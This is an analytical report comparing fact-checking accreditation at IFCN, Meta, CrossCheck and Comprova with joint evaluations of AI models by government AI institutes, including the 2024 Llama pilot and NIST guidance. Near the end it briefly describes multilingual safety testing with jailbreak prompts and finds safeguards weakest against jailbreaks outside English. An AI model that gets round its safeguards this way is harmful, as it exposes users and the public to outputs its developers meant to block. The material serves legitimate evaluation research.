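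Neither side's evidence can settle whether the program as a whole was biased. The disputed cases came to light because someone complained, so they are not a representative sample. Counting verdicts against each party doesn't help much either. Suppose one party makes 300 false claims in a year and its rival makes 100. A neutral fact-checker that reviews a tenth of each will publish 30 verdicts against the first party and 10 against the second. If each party instead made 200 false claims, a biased fact-checker would publish the same numbers by reviewing 15% of the first party's claims and 5% of the second's.

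A better test would start with a random sample of public claims. Raters with different political views would judge the claims without seeing who had made them, as far as the wording allowed. Researchers could detect bias in rating by comparing those judgments with the fact-checker's own verdicts, and bias in selection by comparing how many of each side's false claims it had covered. The network's accreditation process includes neither comparison, so a certificate is weak evidence against the accusation of bias.

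AI evaluators face the same question about selection. An institute could score every answer correctly and still give a misleading comparison of two developers if it tested one of them mainly on its weak points.

### Meta replaces fact-checkers with its users

In January 2025, days before Trump's second inauguration, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end the program in the United States. He said fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created, and he presented the change as a return to free expression. Meta would instead use Community Notes, a system modeled on X's. Users write notes about posts, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

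According to an IFCN newsletter, Holan objected that this condition would leave many plainly false posts without a note. Later evidence partly supports the objection. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that only 3.0% of the Instagram posts fact-checked by the US bureau of the news agency AFP since April 2025 carried a note, compared with 20.5% of the X posts it had checked. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many US posts a day as the old program did, and that its system is newer than X's.

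Both statements can be true, because users and professional fact-checkers choose different posts. Meta's figure counts the posts that get a note, without accounting for how harmful or widely seen they were. Mantzarlis, a former director of the network, measured coverage of claims that one professional newsroom had thought worth checking. Neither figure shows which system does more to correct important falsehoods. To find out, someone would have to compare how the two systems handled the same sample of posts.

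Outside the United States, Meta has kept paying fact-checkers so far. Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America. Users there can write notes, but other people can't yet see them. Meta left out Brazil, its largest market in the region, and gave no date for a full launch. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking. It pointed out that notes often rely on professional fact-checks, so ending payment for those checks could also make the notes worse. LatamChequea, a network of 47 fact-checking projects in the region, asked Meta to add notes without ending the paid program. The report came from AFP, which has a stake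 in the outcome because Meta pays it for fact-checking in 26 languages.

### How much of the money came from Meta

The network's annual surveys show that its members had come to depend on Meta for much of their income. Meta provided 45.2% of fact-checkers' income in 2022, according to Poynter (2023). IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), based on 141 organizations, puts Meta's average share at 45.5% for 2024 and 34.3% for 2025, when grants overtook Meta as the largest source.

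The 2025 averages for all sources add up to about 128%, so they cannot all be shares of the same organizations' income. Each average probably leaves out organizations that reported nothing from that source. Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) reads the 2024 figure this way, as an average for organizations in Meta's program. The survey's more detailed question is easier to interpret. Of the 85 organizations that answered it, 37.7% got more than half of their 2025 revenue from Meta, and 21.2% got more than three-quarters. Using the midpoint of each answer range, the average is about 49% among those that knew their share, so the 34.3% figure may understate how much participants relied on the program.

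Many members struggled in 2025. Revenue fell at 45.3% of the organizations, and 38.3% cut full-time staff. About two-thirds called themselves financially vulnerable, and another 8.8% said they were in crisis. Meta was one of several causes. The US government had also ended its foreign aid agency, USAID, and income from TikTok's fact-checking program had fallen by more than half. Some closures were more clearly linked to Meta. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, for example, stopped publishing after it lost its revenue from both Meta and TikTok.

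Most organizations survived, however. More than 30 fact-checking projects closed in 2025 and only 10 opened, but Ryan counted 437 active in June 2026, about 4% fewer than a year earlier. These figures are weak evidence of what would happen if Meta left everywhere, because the company has so far ended its program in only one country. Nearly 160 projects, about a third of the world total, were in the program in early 2025.

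The network has tried to fill part of the gap, awarding $2.6 million to 43 organizations in 2025. If Meta's claim to have spent more than $100 million between 2016 and early 2022 is accurate, the company had been spending roughly $19 million a year, about seven times as much. More than half of the surveyed organizations received some form of support from the network in 2025, about the same share as the year before. The network therefore helps fund many of the organizations that it also decides whether to certify.

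In 2025 the network began a full review of its code, covering the use of AI, fact-checkers' safety and the boundaries of commercial work. Rules on commercial work seem overdue, given that one customer supplied so much of the field's income.

### Designing accreditation for AI evaluators

The network's assessors can confirm that a fact-checker publishes its sources, funders and corrections, but not that its next verdict will be right. An accreditor of AI evaluators could test accuracy directly by giving each applicant a set of models with 20 planted faults, such as a disabled safeguard, and requiring the applicant to find at least 15. If the faults are independent, an evaluator that finds 90% of such faults would pass about 99% of the time, while one that finds half would pass about 2% of the time. The accreditor would have to change the faults regularly so that applicants don't learn what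 to look for. It could also have two assessors review some applications separately to see whether they agree.

Meta's power came from the contract, and accreditation did little to limit it. Even if the company never tried to change a verdict, it decided which speakers were exempt, how a rating affected a post and when to suspend a partner. An AI developer that pays for an evaluation could similarly exclude a product or a kind of misuse, so the consortium's report should list everything the developer excluded. Only the consortium should be able to suspend a site, and only on grounds it has already published. Any appeal against a site's result should go to a different site. Newsrooms in the CrossCheck and Comprova projects go further by approving each other's verdicts before publication.

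Rules about influence don't protect a consortium from a funder leaving, and neither does adding members who all depend on that funder. Glenn Kessler, the former *Washington Post* fact-checker, called it risky to depend on "the whims of one entity" in an interview for VERA Files' *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*. A consortium could cap each developer's share of its budget, require a year's notice before a funder withdraws and keep a reserve. If a developer that paid 45% of the costs left without notice, a reserve worth six months of total spending would cover the gap for about 13 months, which should be long enough to finish current evaluations and look for other funding.

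## CrossCheck and Comprova: newsrooms that approve each other's verdicts

The International Fact-Checking Network certifies how its members work but leaves them to reach their own verdicts, so two certified newsrooms can rate the same claim differently. CrossCheck in France and Comprova in Brazil tried to prevent this by having rival newsrooms approve each verdict before it was published. Whether this is worth the extra work depends partly on how often fact-checkers disagree when they work separately.

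### Fact-checkers working apart

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared two US outlets, PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. According to *FACTors* (2025), a study of the fact-checking field, Lim analyzed 1,503 fact-checks from 2013 to 2016. Both outlets had rated only about one statement in ten. The outlets agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on ratings in the middle of the scale, such as "half true". In an earlier draft, Lim reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 and called it too low for social science, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017).

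Poynter (2017), which has a stake in PolitiFact, pointed out that the draft gave the number of shared claims as 65, 70 and 71 in different places. The draft also counted 14 pairs of ratings as opposites when none of them were. Even without these errors, a sample of about 70 claims leaves kappa uncertain. If the outlets would have agreed on a quarter of the claims by chance, the 95% interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.67.

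Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, got a much more favorable result from a larger sample. They collected more than 24,000 articles that four organizations had published between January 2016 and August 2022, and used software to find claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. According to an appendix, *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement* (2023), the software found 749 matches among 11,639 claims (6.4%), and the two ratings conflicted in 228 of them. After examining those pairs by hand, the researchers concluded that only one was a real conflict. Some of the differences came from wording, as when PolitiFact took "anyone" to mean "any American" and rated the claim Mostly False (*Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news*, 2023).

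Agreement was therefore 70% before the manual review and 99.9% after it. The 70% figure probably understates agreement, because it includes pairs that were not quite the same claim. The 99.9% figure is too high, partly because the researchers could see both ratings when they decided whether a difference mattered. They also seem to have reviewed only the pairs that conflicted, so any mismatched claims among the other 521 pairs still count as agreement.

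Fact-checkers mostly choose claims that turn out to be false, which also raises their rate of agreement. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that 39 organizations rated only 8% of about 116,000 claims true. Two fact-checkers who each called 8% of claims true at random would agree on whether a claim was true 85% of the time. In *Cross-Checking Journalistic Fact-Checkers* (2023), Markowitz, Levine and colleagues compared PolitiFact and the *Post* on President Trump's false and misleading statements. The *Post* had covered 77.4% of the statements that PolitiFact checked, far more than in Lim's sample. The outlets agreed only moderately on how deceptive a statement was, but did not dispute the basic verdict. Some of that agreement was guaranteed because the study used statements that fact-checkers had already found false or misleading.

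Rating scales cause some of the disagreement. *VeriTaS* (2026) notes that labels such as "half true", "legend" and "three Pinocchios" often combine several judgments. It replaces them with four separate judgments: whether an image or video is authentic, whether it appears in the right context, whether the claim is true, and whether missing context creates a false impression. Fact-checkers' individual habits may matter too. In another appendix, *Rating preference across authors* (2023), Lee and colleagues found that some Snopes writers used extreme ratings more often than others, though those writers may have had clearer claims to check.

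Experts can disagree even with the same evidence and a simple scale. For *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts judged each of five claims using research abstracts, and agreement stayed low after several rounds of refining the task. Five claims is a very small sample, but *NewsBench* (2026) found something similar for news. Experts choosing between only two labels reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.51). One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably differ over how much evidence "most" requires.

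Averaging several people's ratings reduces this noise. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, had three professional fact-checkers research 207 articles, while 1,128 Americans rated them from the headline and opening alone. The average rating from a small, politically balanced lay group correlated with the professionals' average about as well as the professionals' ratings correlated with each other. That comparison favors the lay group, because an average of three professionals is less noisy than any one of them. If any two professionals' ratings had a correlation of 0.6, a fourth professional's would have a correlation of 0.70 with the average of the other three. The lay group was therefore somewhat less useful than one more professional, but it cost only about $0.90 per article, according to MIT News.

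### CrossCheck: two endorsements and a final review

First Draft, a nonprofit that trains journalists to verify online material, ran CrossCheck from February 27 to May 5, 2017, before and during the French presidential election. Google funded the project and Facebook paid for advertising. *The Impact of CrossCheck on Journalists & the Audience* (Smyrnaios, Chauvet and Marty, 2017) counts 33 newsrooms and 67 published reports. First Draft's figure of 37 partners includes universities, nonprofits and technology companies.

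Journalists and student editors used software that showed which posts were spreading fastest to look for claims, and the public sent in more than 600 questions. Partners prioritized claims about the campaign that nobody had yet investigated. They ignored rumors that few people had seen, because a report might spread them further.

Whoever had the right skills or contacts then investigated the claim. Journalists opened an online card for it and worked through a checklist, recording where the content first appeared, who created it and when, and what independent evidence they found. Updates to the card went automatically to a shared chat channel, where the other newsrooms could comment.

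A newsroom that approved a report added its logo to it. Once a report had at least two endorsements, a project editor wrote a summary and AFP journalists did a final review. The partners had few fixed rules for handling objections and mostly talked until they agreed. They argued about how cautious to be and whether to debunk satire that many readers had taken seriously. One participant said they never managed to define a threshold for satire.

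### Comprova: three logos

In 2018 First Draft took the method to Brazil, working with Abraji, the country's association of investigative journalists. Dias, Pimenta and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Impact of a Collaborative Journalism Project*, describe how 24 newsrooms worked together for 12 weeks around the presidential election. They published 146 reports, which found 135 claims false or misleading and nine true. The other two reports explained the project. (The evaluation sometimes gives the total as 147, but its categories add up to 146.)

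The public sent almost 68,000 new tips by WhatsApp. Interns sorted these, and editors chose claims about the presidential race that were spreading widely and could seriously harm public debate. An editor then asked which newsrooms were interested and assigned journalists, usually two or three per claim. The journalists collected documents, interviews and the results of image checks in a shared file, where they also drafted the report.

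At least three newsrooms had to approve the draft by adding their logos. If a newsroom objected, an editor reviewed the text and could send it back for changes. If nothing changed, the objector could withhold its logo, but it could not stop publication once three others had added theirs. A board drawn from ten of the newsrooms could arbitrate conflicts, though it never had to.

The newsrooms that signed were not always independent of the investigation. Two of the 12 newsrooms listed as having cross-checked one report had investigated it themselves. The rule is now stricter, according to GIJN's *Brazilian Fact-Check Project Shifts Strategy to Fight Misinformation*, which describes the project after it grew to 42 outlets.

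| | CrossCheck, 2017 | Comprova, 2018 | Comprova, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsrooms | 33 | 24 | 42 |
| Reports | 67 | 146 | Still publishing |
| Investigators | Whoever had the skills | Usually two or three journalists | Usually three, from different outlets |
| Approval needed | Two newsrooms, then AFP | Three newsrooms | Three newsrooms that did not investigate |

Comprova has also stopped using labels such as "false" and "misleading", because its editors concluded that these labels put off the people most affected by misinformation. The change may well help readers, but researchers no longer have a simple verdict to compare with other fact-checkers' ratings.

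### What the evaluations measured

First Draft commissioned both evaluations, and people who had worked on the projects helped write them. Chauvet had been a CrossCheck project editor, and Pimenta had helped build the Comprova coalition. Pimenta acknowledged that this involvement might have affected the account and that journalists might have been reluctant to criticize the project. The CrossCheck evaluators interviewed 16 journalists and editors after the project ended. The Comprova evaluators held 42 interviews with 26 people, some at the start of the project and some at the end, and studied chat messages and working documents. Neither evaluation compared the projects with similar newsrooms working alone.

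Participants in both projects were proud of having made no mistakes. CrossCheck issued no corrections, and Dias and colleagues report no errors at Comprova. But neither evaluation describes outsiders rechecking a sample of verdicts, so some errors may have gone unnoticed. Even if someone had rechecked all 144 Comprova verdicts and found them correct, the underlying error rate could plausibly be as high as about 2%.

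CrossCheck's journalists sometimes waited several hours for approval from partners who had other work to do. At Comprova, gathering evidence caused most of the delay. On October 5, two days before the first round of voting, the team learned of a video claiming that a statistical rule called Benford's law showed a 73% probability of fraud in Brazil's 2014 election. Another fact-checking service labeled the claim fake the next day, relying mainly on a statement from the electoral court. Comprova's journalists interviewed six experts and produced a much better supported report, but they didn't publish it until October 10, three days after the first round.

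Eleven newsrooms approved and signed that report in no more than about two hours on the last evening. The working file was 30 pages long. The chat messages that Dias and colleagues reproduce from those hours are mostly about missing words, capital letters and the spelling of a name. They look more like proofreading than an attempt to find a flaw in the argument, though some reviewers may have checked the evidence without commenting on it.

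Rivalry was less of a problem than the organizers had feared. CrossCheck's journalists said debunking rumors felt like a public service, without the usual race to publish first. Some worried at the start that others would use the results without contributing. Contributions were uneven, partly because local newsrooms could help most with local rumors. Journalists in both projects said they had learned from their competitors. At Comprova, one of the 13 reporters interviewed at the end did not want to join another such project, citing exhaustion and hostile comments from readers.

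Both projects displayed the newsrooms' logos partly in the hope that readers would trust a joint verdict more. CrossCheck's readers said they did, but the evidence came from 29 survey responses and seven interviews with people who had already engaged with the project. Comprova's evaluators ran an experiment with 511 Brazilian adults, who rated their belief in a claim from 1 to 11. A report debunking a video of a supposed pro-Bolsonaro demonstration in Jerusalem lowered average belief from 6.81 to 5.50. Participants rated the same claim before and after the report, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The evaluators found no evidence that the number of logos affected belief in the report or Comprova's credibility.

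### What approval caught and missed

One Comprova report shows the value and the limits of approval. In September 2018, a Facebook post claimed that three Army trucks had taken part in a motorcade led by an ally of Jair Bolsonaro, which would have broken electoral law. Journalists from three newsrooms found that the Army had sold the trucks and a tourism company now owned them, although their doors still carried an old Army coat of arms. Comprova's editor changed the draft verdict from "false" to "misleading" because the trucks had once belonged to the Army.

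A journalist who had not worked on the investigation then objected to the headline because it still said "Army trucks", in quotation marks. A colleague suggested saying that the trucks belonged to a tourism company, not the Army. Twelve newsrooms approved the revised version, although the project had not yet defined its label in writing. The first journalist then asked how "false" differed from "misleading". The editor replied that "false" implied deliberate deception, and circulated written definitions the next morning, about seven weeks after the project's first report.

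The rule of three logos is also weaker than it sounds, because it sets a minimum number of approvals but no maximum number of objections. Suppose 21 newsrooms read a doubtful draft and each has a 30% chance of approving it. At least three will approve it 97% of the time, even though most would reject it. If the project chose three reviewers in advance and required all of them to approve, the draft would pass only 2.7% of the time. The rule did not require Comprova's editors to take objections seriously, though they seem to have done so, as they did with the headline.

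Readers could not see dissent either. Half of Comprova's newsrooms did not sign the truck report, and a missing logo could mean that a newsroom objected, was busy or never read the draft. A consensus rule also favors claims that are easy to settle. Comprova dropped about 50 investigations, roughly a quarter of those it began, because the evidence fell short of its standards. In one, a woman in a viral video claimed to be related to the candidate Ciro Gomes, and neither she nor the campaign seemed able to prove it. Dropping it was sensible, because an "inconclusive" verdict would have publicized a trivial rumor. But Comprova's clean record covers only the claims its journalists felt able to settle.

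### Rating first and approving afterwards

Independent rating would have exposed the problem with the labels before publication. Suppose five raters had seen the evidence about the trucks, but not a draft or each other's answers, and three had chosen "false" and two "misleading". Only four of the ten pairs of raters would have agreed. Narrower questions would have shown why they disagreed. All five would probably have said that the Army did not own the trucks on the day of the motorcade, but they might have differed on whether the person who posted the claim meant to deceive. An adjudicator could then have clarified the definition and chosen a label, and the report could have included the original split.

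This method has its own weaknesses. If the shared evidence had been wrong about who owned the trucks, all five raters would probably have made the same mistake. Raters who only choose a label would never have seen or improved the headline. Adjudicating only the disagreements can also miss errors. *NewsBench* used senior experts to settle its reference labels, and a fact-checker later reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had marked true but an AI judge had marked false. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous.

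An AI consortium can combine the two methods. Sites would first score a shared set of answers separately, and the consortium would save those scores before anyone discussed them. Adjudicators would settle the disagreements and recheck a random sample of the answers the sites agreed on. The consortium would then send the draft report and the underlying logs to three named reviewers at sites that had not run the test, with a deadline of perhaps five working days. Each reviewer would approve or object and list what they had checked. The consortium would print any remaining objections in the report and record a missed deadline as "not reviewed" rather than as approval.

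## The first joint test by government AI institutes: one model and three sets of scores

The newsrooms in CrossCheck and Comprova settled their disagreements before publishing, so readers saw only the final verdicts. Government AI institutes were more open about their first joint test, in late 2024. Teams from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same model on the same public benchmarks (standard sets of test items), got different scores, and published an explanation. On a mathematics test, technical faults caused most of the gap. On a reading test, the gap reflected how each team chose to prompt the model.

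### The Network behind the test

The three institutes belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco on November 20, 2024. Its ten members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) says the new name reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, pointed out that the new name omits "safety", which the UK and US institutes had already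 dropped from their own names.

Members have different reasons for taking part. The UK government emphasizes public trust, which it hopes will encourage people to adopt AI. The US center takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). These aims could affect which models and risks the members agree to test together, though they shouldn't affect how a team marks a mathematics problem.

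### How the three teams worked

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes published for the San Francisco meeting, describes the pilot. The teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta had publicly released, so they did not depend on Meta for access. Their technical experts met weekly in October and November. Each team recorded its settings, such as the randomness allowed in the model's answers and their maximum length. The teams used two software platforms, Inspect from the UK institute and Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, partly to learn how well the two could work together.

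The institutes chose three benchmarks. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to check whether the model makes something up. MMMLU tests the model in 14 languages. The institutes knew that GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 were probably too easy to distinguish the best models, but they wanted to practice working together. The scores are therefore more useful for learning about the evaluators than about Llama.

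The published MMMLU results come only from the US team. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The team wrote its step-by-step reasoning examples in English for every language, which may have contributed to the gap. Members later suggested working with native speakers and writing examples in each language. They ran two more joint tests in 2025, in fewer languages but with people checking the answers.

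### GSM8K: a fault that showed up in the logs

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples, but their first scores differed by 6.5 percentage points.

| Institute | First score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | Unchanged |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | Unchanged |

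The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to token limits and output parsing. A token is a word or part of a word, and a token limit caps the length of an answer. If the limit is too low, the model runs out of space before it finishes its reasoning. In parsing, software picks the final answer out of the model's text. A parser that expects "18" might reject "$18.00 per day". In both cases, a question the model can solve counts as a failure.

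The institutes did not publish how much each problem contributed. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so if Singapore ran them all, the correction added about 83 correct answers to its score. Its final score was about three correct answers below the US score.

The UK score stayed 1.6 points below the US score, a gap of about 21 questions. Chance probably does not explain this gap, although the institutes described the final results as aligned. The ± figures match one standard error for a test of 1,319 questions. If the teams had used separate questions, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. They used the same questions, so the standard error is smaller. It would be about 0.6 points if their results on individual questions had a correlation of 0.5, and the gap is nearly three times that. The UK team's different worked examples may be responsible, as may differences in where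 each team hosted the model or in its numerical precision. The institutes listed hosting and precision as possible influences but did not report them for each team.

### SQuAD 2.0: a choice that debugging can't remove

For SQuAD 2.0, the teams followed the same broad strategy but deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much this mattered.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
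|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The F1 score compares the words in the model's answer with those in a reference answer. Precision (P) is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). If the reference is "1066" and the model writes "It was 1066", recall is 1 and precision is 1/3, so the answer scores 0.5. If the US team's instructions asked for short answers, part of its lead may come from shorter answers rather than better reading.

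All three scores are correct. The US score is the best guide to what the model can do, though even it may be too low, because better prompts could raise it. A company that plans to use the model with simple instructions may learn more from the UK score. The average, 77.8, does not describe any of the three setups. The institutes concluded that reporting a range of scores from different prompting strategies gave a fuller picture, which seems right.

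Each team ran a different prompt, so the results do not show which choices mattered most. Singapore's lead of 4.2 points over the UK may come from its four worked examples. It could also come from an undetected fault in either team's code, since the faults on GSM8K had lowered Singapore's score by 6.3 points. The teams could have separated these explanations by each running all three prompts, for nine runs in total. Each prompt would get a similar score from every team if the prompts were responsible, whereas a team with faulty code would probably differ from the others on all three.

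The US team also spent extra time improving its prompts for this benchmark. The institutes did not report whether the team used separate questions to do this. If it tuned its prompts on the questions it later scored, the score of 82.7 may overstate how well the model would do on new questions.

### What the agreement proves

The three final GSM8K scores are weaker evidence that Llama solves about 95 or 96% of these problems than three independent results would be, because Singapore corrected its setup after the teams had compared scores. The teams also had less reason to keep looking for faults once their scores were close.

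This kind of debugging can make a joint result less accurate while bringing the teams' scores closer together. Suppose a model's true score is 70%. Each team has a 20% chance of a fault that raises its score by 5 points, a 20% chance of one that lowers it by 5 points, and a 60% chance of neither. On average the faults cancel out. If the teams find and fix only the faults that lower scores, the average rises to 71%, while the standard deviation between teams falls from 3.2 to 2.0 points. In the pilot, the team that revised its score was the one with the lowest score.

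The institutes have a good reply, which is that they found the cause of Singapore's score in the logs rather than adjusting the score until it matched the others. If a token limit cuts off an answer halfway through a calculation, or the software rejects a correct answer, that is a fault whatever the other teams scored. The teams also reviewed the transcripts together, so they could have noticed faults in the higher scores. This makes 96.2% much more credible than 89.9%.

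Singapore's final score mainly confirms that the teams had diagnosed the problem correctly. The US and UK scores, which did not change, are more independent evidence about the model. Outsiders also have to trust the diagnosis, because the published report contains neither the code nor the logs, though there was little need to keep them secret for a public test of school mathematics.

Even fully independent teams could not have ruled out an error that affected them all. If Meta's training data included GSM8K problems, for example, all three teams would have reported inflated scores.

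The institutes deserve credit for publishing Singapore's first score as well as the corrected one. The gap between the two shows how far off a government team's result can be on a simple test, even when the team meets weekly with others and shares its worked examples with one of them. An institute working alone might have published 89.9% as its final result.

### Comparing code before the scores count

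A consortium can prevent much of this by comparing its sites' code on practice questions and then freezing it. It could start by giving every site the same 200 stored answers to mark. Any difference in the marks would have to come from parsing or scoring. Each site would then run the model on perhaps 50 practice questions, and the sites would compare the results question by question and look for answers that had been cut short.

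Fifty questions would probably reveal a fault like Singapore's. It affected about 6.3% of the answers, so the chance of at least one affected answer in 50 is 1 − 0.937⁵⁰, or about 96%. A fault that affects one answer in 200 would probably go unnoticed, but it would change the final score by only about half a point.

After fixing any problems, the sites would record the exact version of their code and run the real questions. As in Many Labs 2, no site would see any results until all had finished. If anyone found a fault later, the report would give the scores before and after the correction, as the pilot's report did for Singapore.

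The institutes also discussed using preregistration to clarify methods before testing, and agreeing on how to report negative results. Preregistration would have helped most with SQuAD 2.0, where the institutes could have chosen one prompt in advance for the headline score and listed the others as variations. It would have helped less with GSM8K, because a team can register a sensible plan and still make a mistake in the code.

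### From a US draft to international guidance

The Network's later guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a document from its US member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until the end of March. The draft is voluntary guidance for technical staff who test AI systems at companies, government bodies or third-party evaluators. Its three parts cover choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results.

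The draft recommends that evaluators report the uncertainty in their scores and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark measured (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). It also advises care with internet access, because a model may look up the answers. CAISI considers automated benchmarks most suitable for structured tasks with verifiable answers that stay the same over time, and less suitable for tasks that are subjective or involve people.

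*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, objected that the draft focused too much on accuracy. It drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using tools over many steps) often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on the next under the same conditions. An agent that passes 70% of the time may always fail the same tasks, in which case its developer knows what to fix. Another with the same pass rate may fail at times its users can't predict.

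The researchers recommended repeated runs as a basic requirement and used five per task themselves. The recommendation is part of a framework for measuring reliability that they were promoting, but it would suit a joint test even without the rest of it. Repeated runs at each site show how much scores vary by chance, which helps to explain small gaps such as the 0.2 points between Singapore and the US on GSM8K.

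In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published eight areas of consensus and five open questions from the Network's San Diego meeting. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should state the purpose of a test before running it and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it. They had not agreed on how flexible report templates should be, how much information evaluators should share, or what to prioritize when money is short.

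### What the July 2026 guidance covers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document adopts three principles from NIST's draft: results should be comparable, tests should resemble real use as far as practical, and evaluators should control costs. It adds more detailed advice on elicitation for third-party evaluators.

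The Network requires scoring to stay the same but allows prompts and settings to vary. By this rule, a joint test should use the same parser at every site, but sites can have good reasons for using different prompts, as they did on SQuAD 2.0 in the pilot. Token limits are settings, so they could vary too, but a limit that accidentally cuts off answers is still a fault.

Evaluators who adjust their prompts should record every change, including those they later discard, along with the reason for it and its effect on the results. If the US team had published such a record for SQuAD 2.0, readers could see how much each change contributed to the team's lead. The Network counts tuning prompts on the final questions among the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation.

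For judge models, the Network also suggests prediction-powered inference, which uses human grades on a sample of answers to correct the overall result. Suppose a judge model passes 80% of 2,000 answers. On a random sample of 200, it passes 82% while people pass 75%, so it is too lenient by 7 points. The corrected estimate is 80 − 7 = 73%. Unlike adding more sites, this method can correct an error that every site shares because they all use the same judge. It works only if the human grades are sound, and the small human sample adds some uncertainty.

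Logs were valuable in the pilot, so the advice is that evaluators should keep the full record of inputs and outputs, with the model version, provider, settings and exact version of the code. They should also label each log as a debugging, tuning or final run. In a joint test, dated labels would show whether a site produced its score before or after comparing results with the other sites.

### What the guidance leaves out

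The document covers only existing automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It excludes agent tests, red-teaming, and studies of how models tend to behave or how much they help people carry out a task. It therefore offers little help with some of the questions that matter most to governments, such as whether an agent can break into a computer network or whether users can get around a model's safeguards. The Network plans to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

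It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. For that, evaluators can turn to the third part of NIST's draft, which the Network still cited as a draft in July. Three members published companion papers on other open questions. Singapore's paper covers tests of whole AI systems, and France's recommends starting from the decision that a test will inform. Canada's paper argues for as much transparency as possible, except for details that could help someone misuse AI or spoil the test. By that standard, the institutes could have published all the code and logs from the 2024 pilot.

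The Network advises evaluators to check that their results are broadly consistent with published scores, using an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions. This check would not have caught the fault in that pilot, because five questions are far too few. A setup that scores 96.2% would get all five right 82% of the time, and one that scores 89.9% would do so 59% of the time, so a perfect result would hardly distinguish them. The larger set of questions for tuning prompts would work much better.

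The document also gives preregistration less prominence than the pilot might suggest. The Network calls it best practice only in the glossary and does not include it among the steps for running a test. The document has no rules for joint tests, such as when sites may see each other's scores or who decides whether a late correction is justified, so a consortium would have to write these itself.

The US center's independence has come into question since it wrote the NIST draft. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, and its new name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), another version of the same Associated Press story, reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. None of this shows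 that it has stopped sharing results with other institutes. But the teams in the pilot found Singapore's fault by exchanging code and logs, so a consortium should require every site to commit to doing the same before testing starts. If a site later refuses, the consortium should report its score separately and leave it out of the joint result.

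## The later government tests: human annotators and AI judges in nine languages

In the 2024 pilot, the institutes could trace differences in scores to faulty code because a mathematics problem has one right answer. In their next two joint tests, they assessed whether AI systems behaved safely, which people can reasonably judge differently. Raters in each country labelled the results, and their labels often differed from the verdicts of judge models. But the institutes published no figure for how often raters disagreed with each other, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from errors by the judge models.

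### Ten languages and one judge model

Institutes from eight countries and the European Union carried out the second test around February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The institutes gave two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules).

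Singapore ran the tests in every language and wrote the labelling guide. The other institutes supplied most of the translators and raters, called annotators. Some relied on outside experts. Australia, for example, used researchers from five other organizations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

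On average across languages, raters found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and were weakest against jailbreaking.

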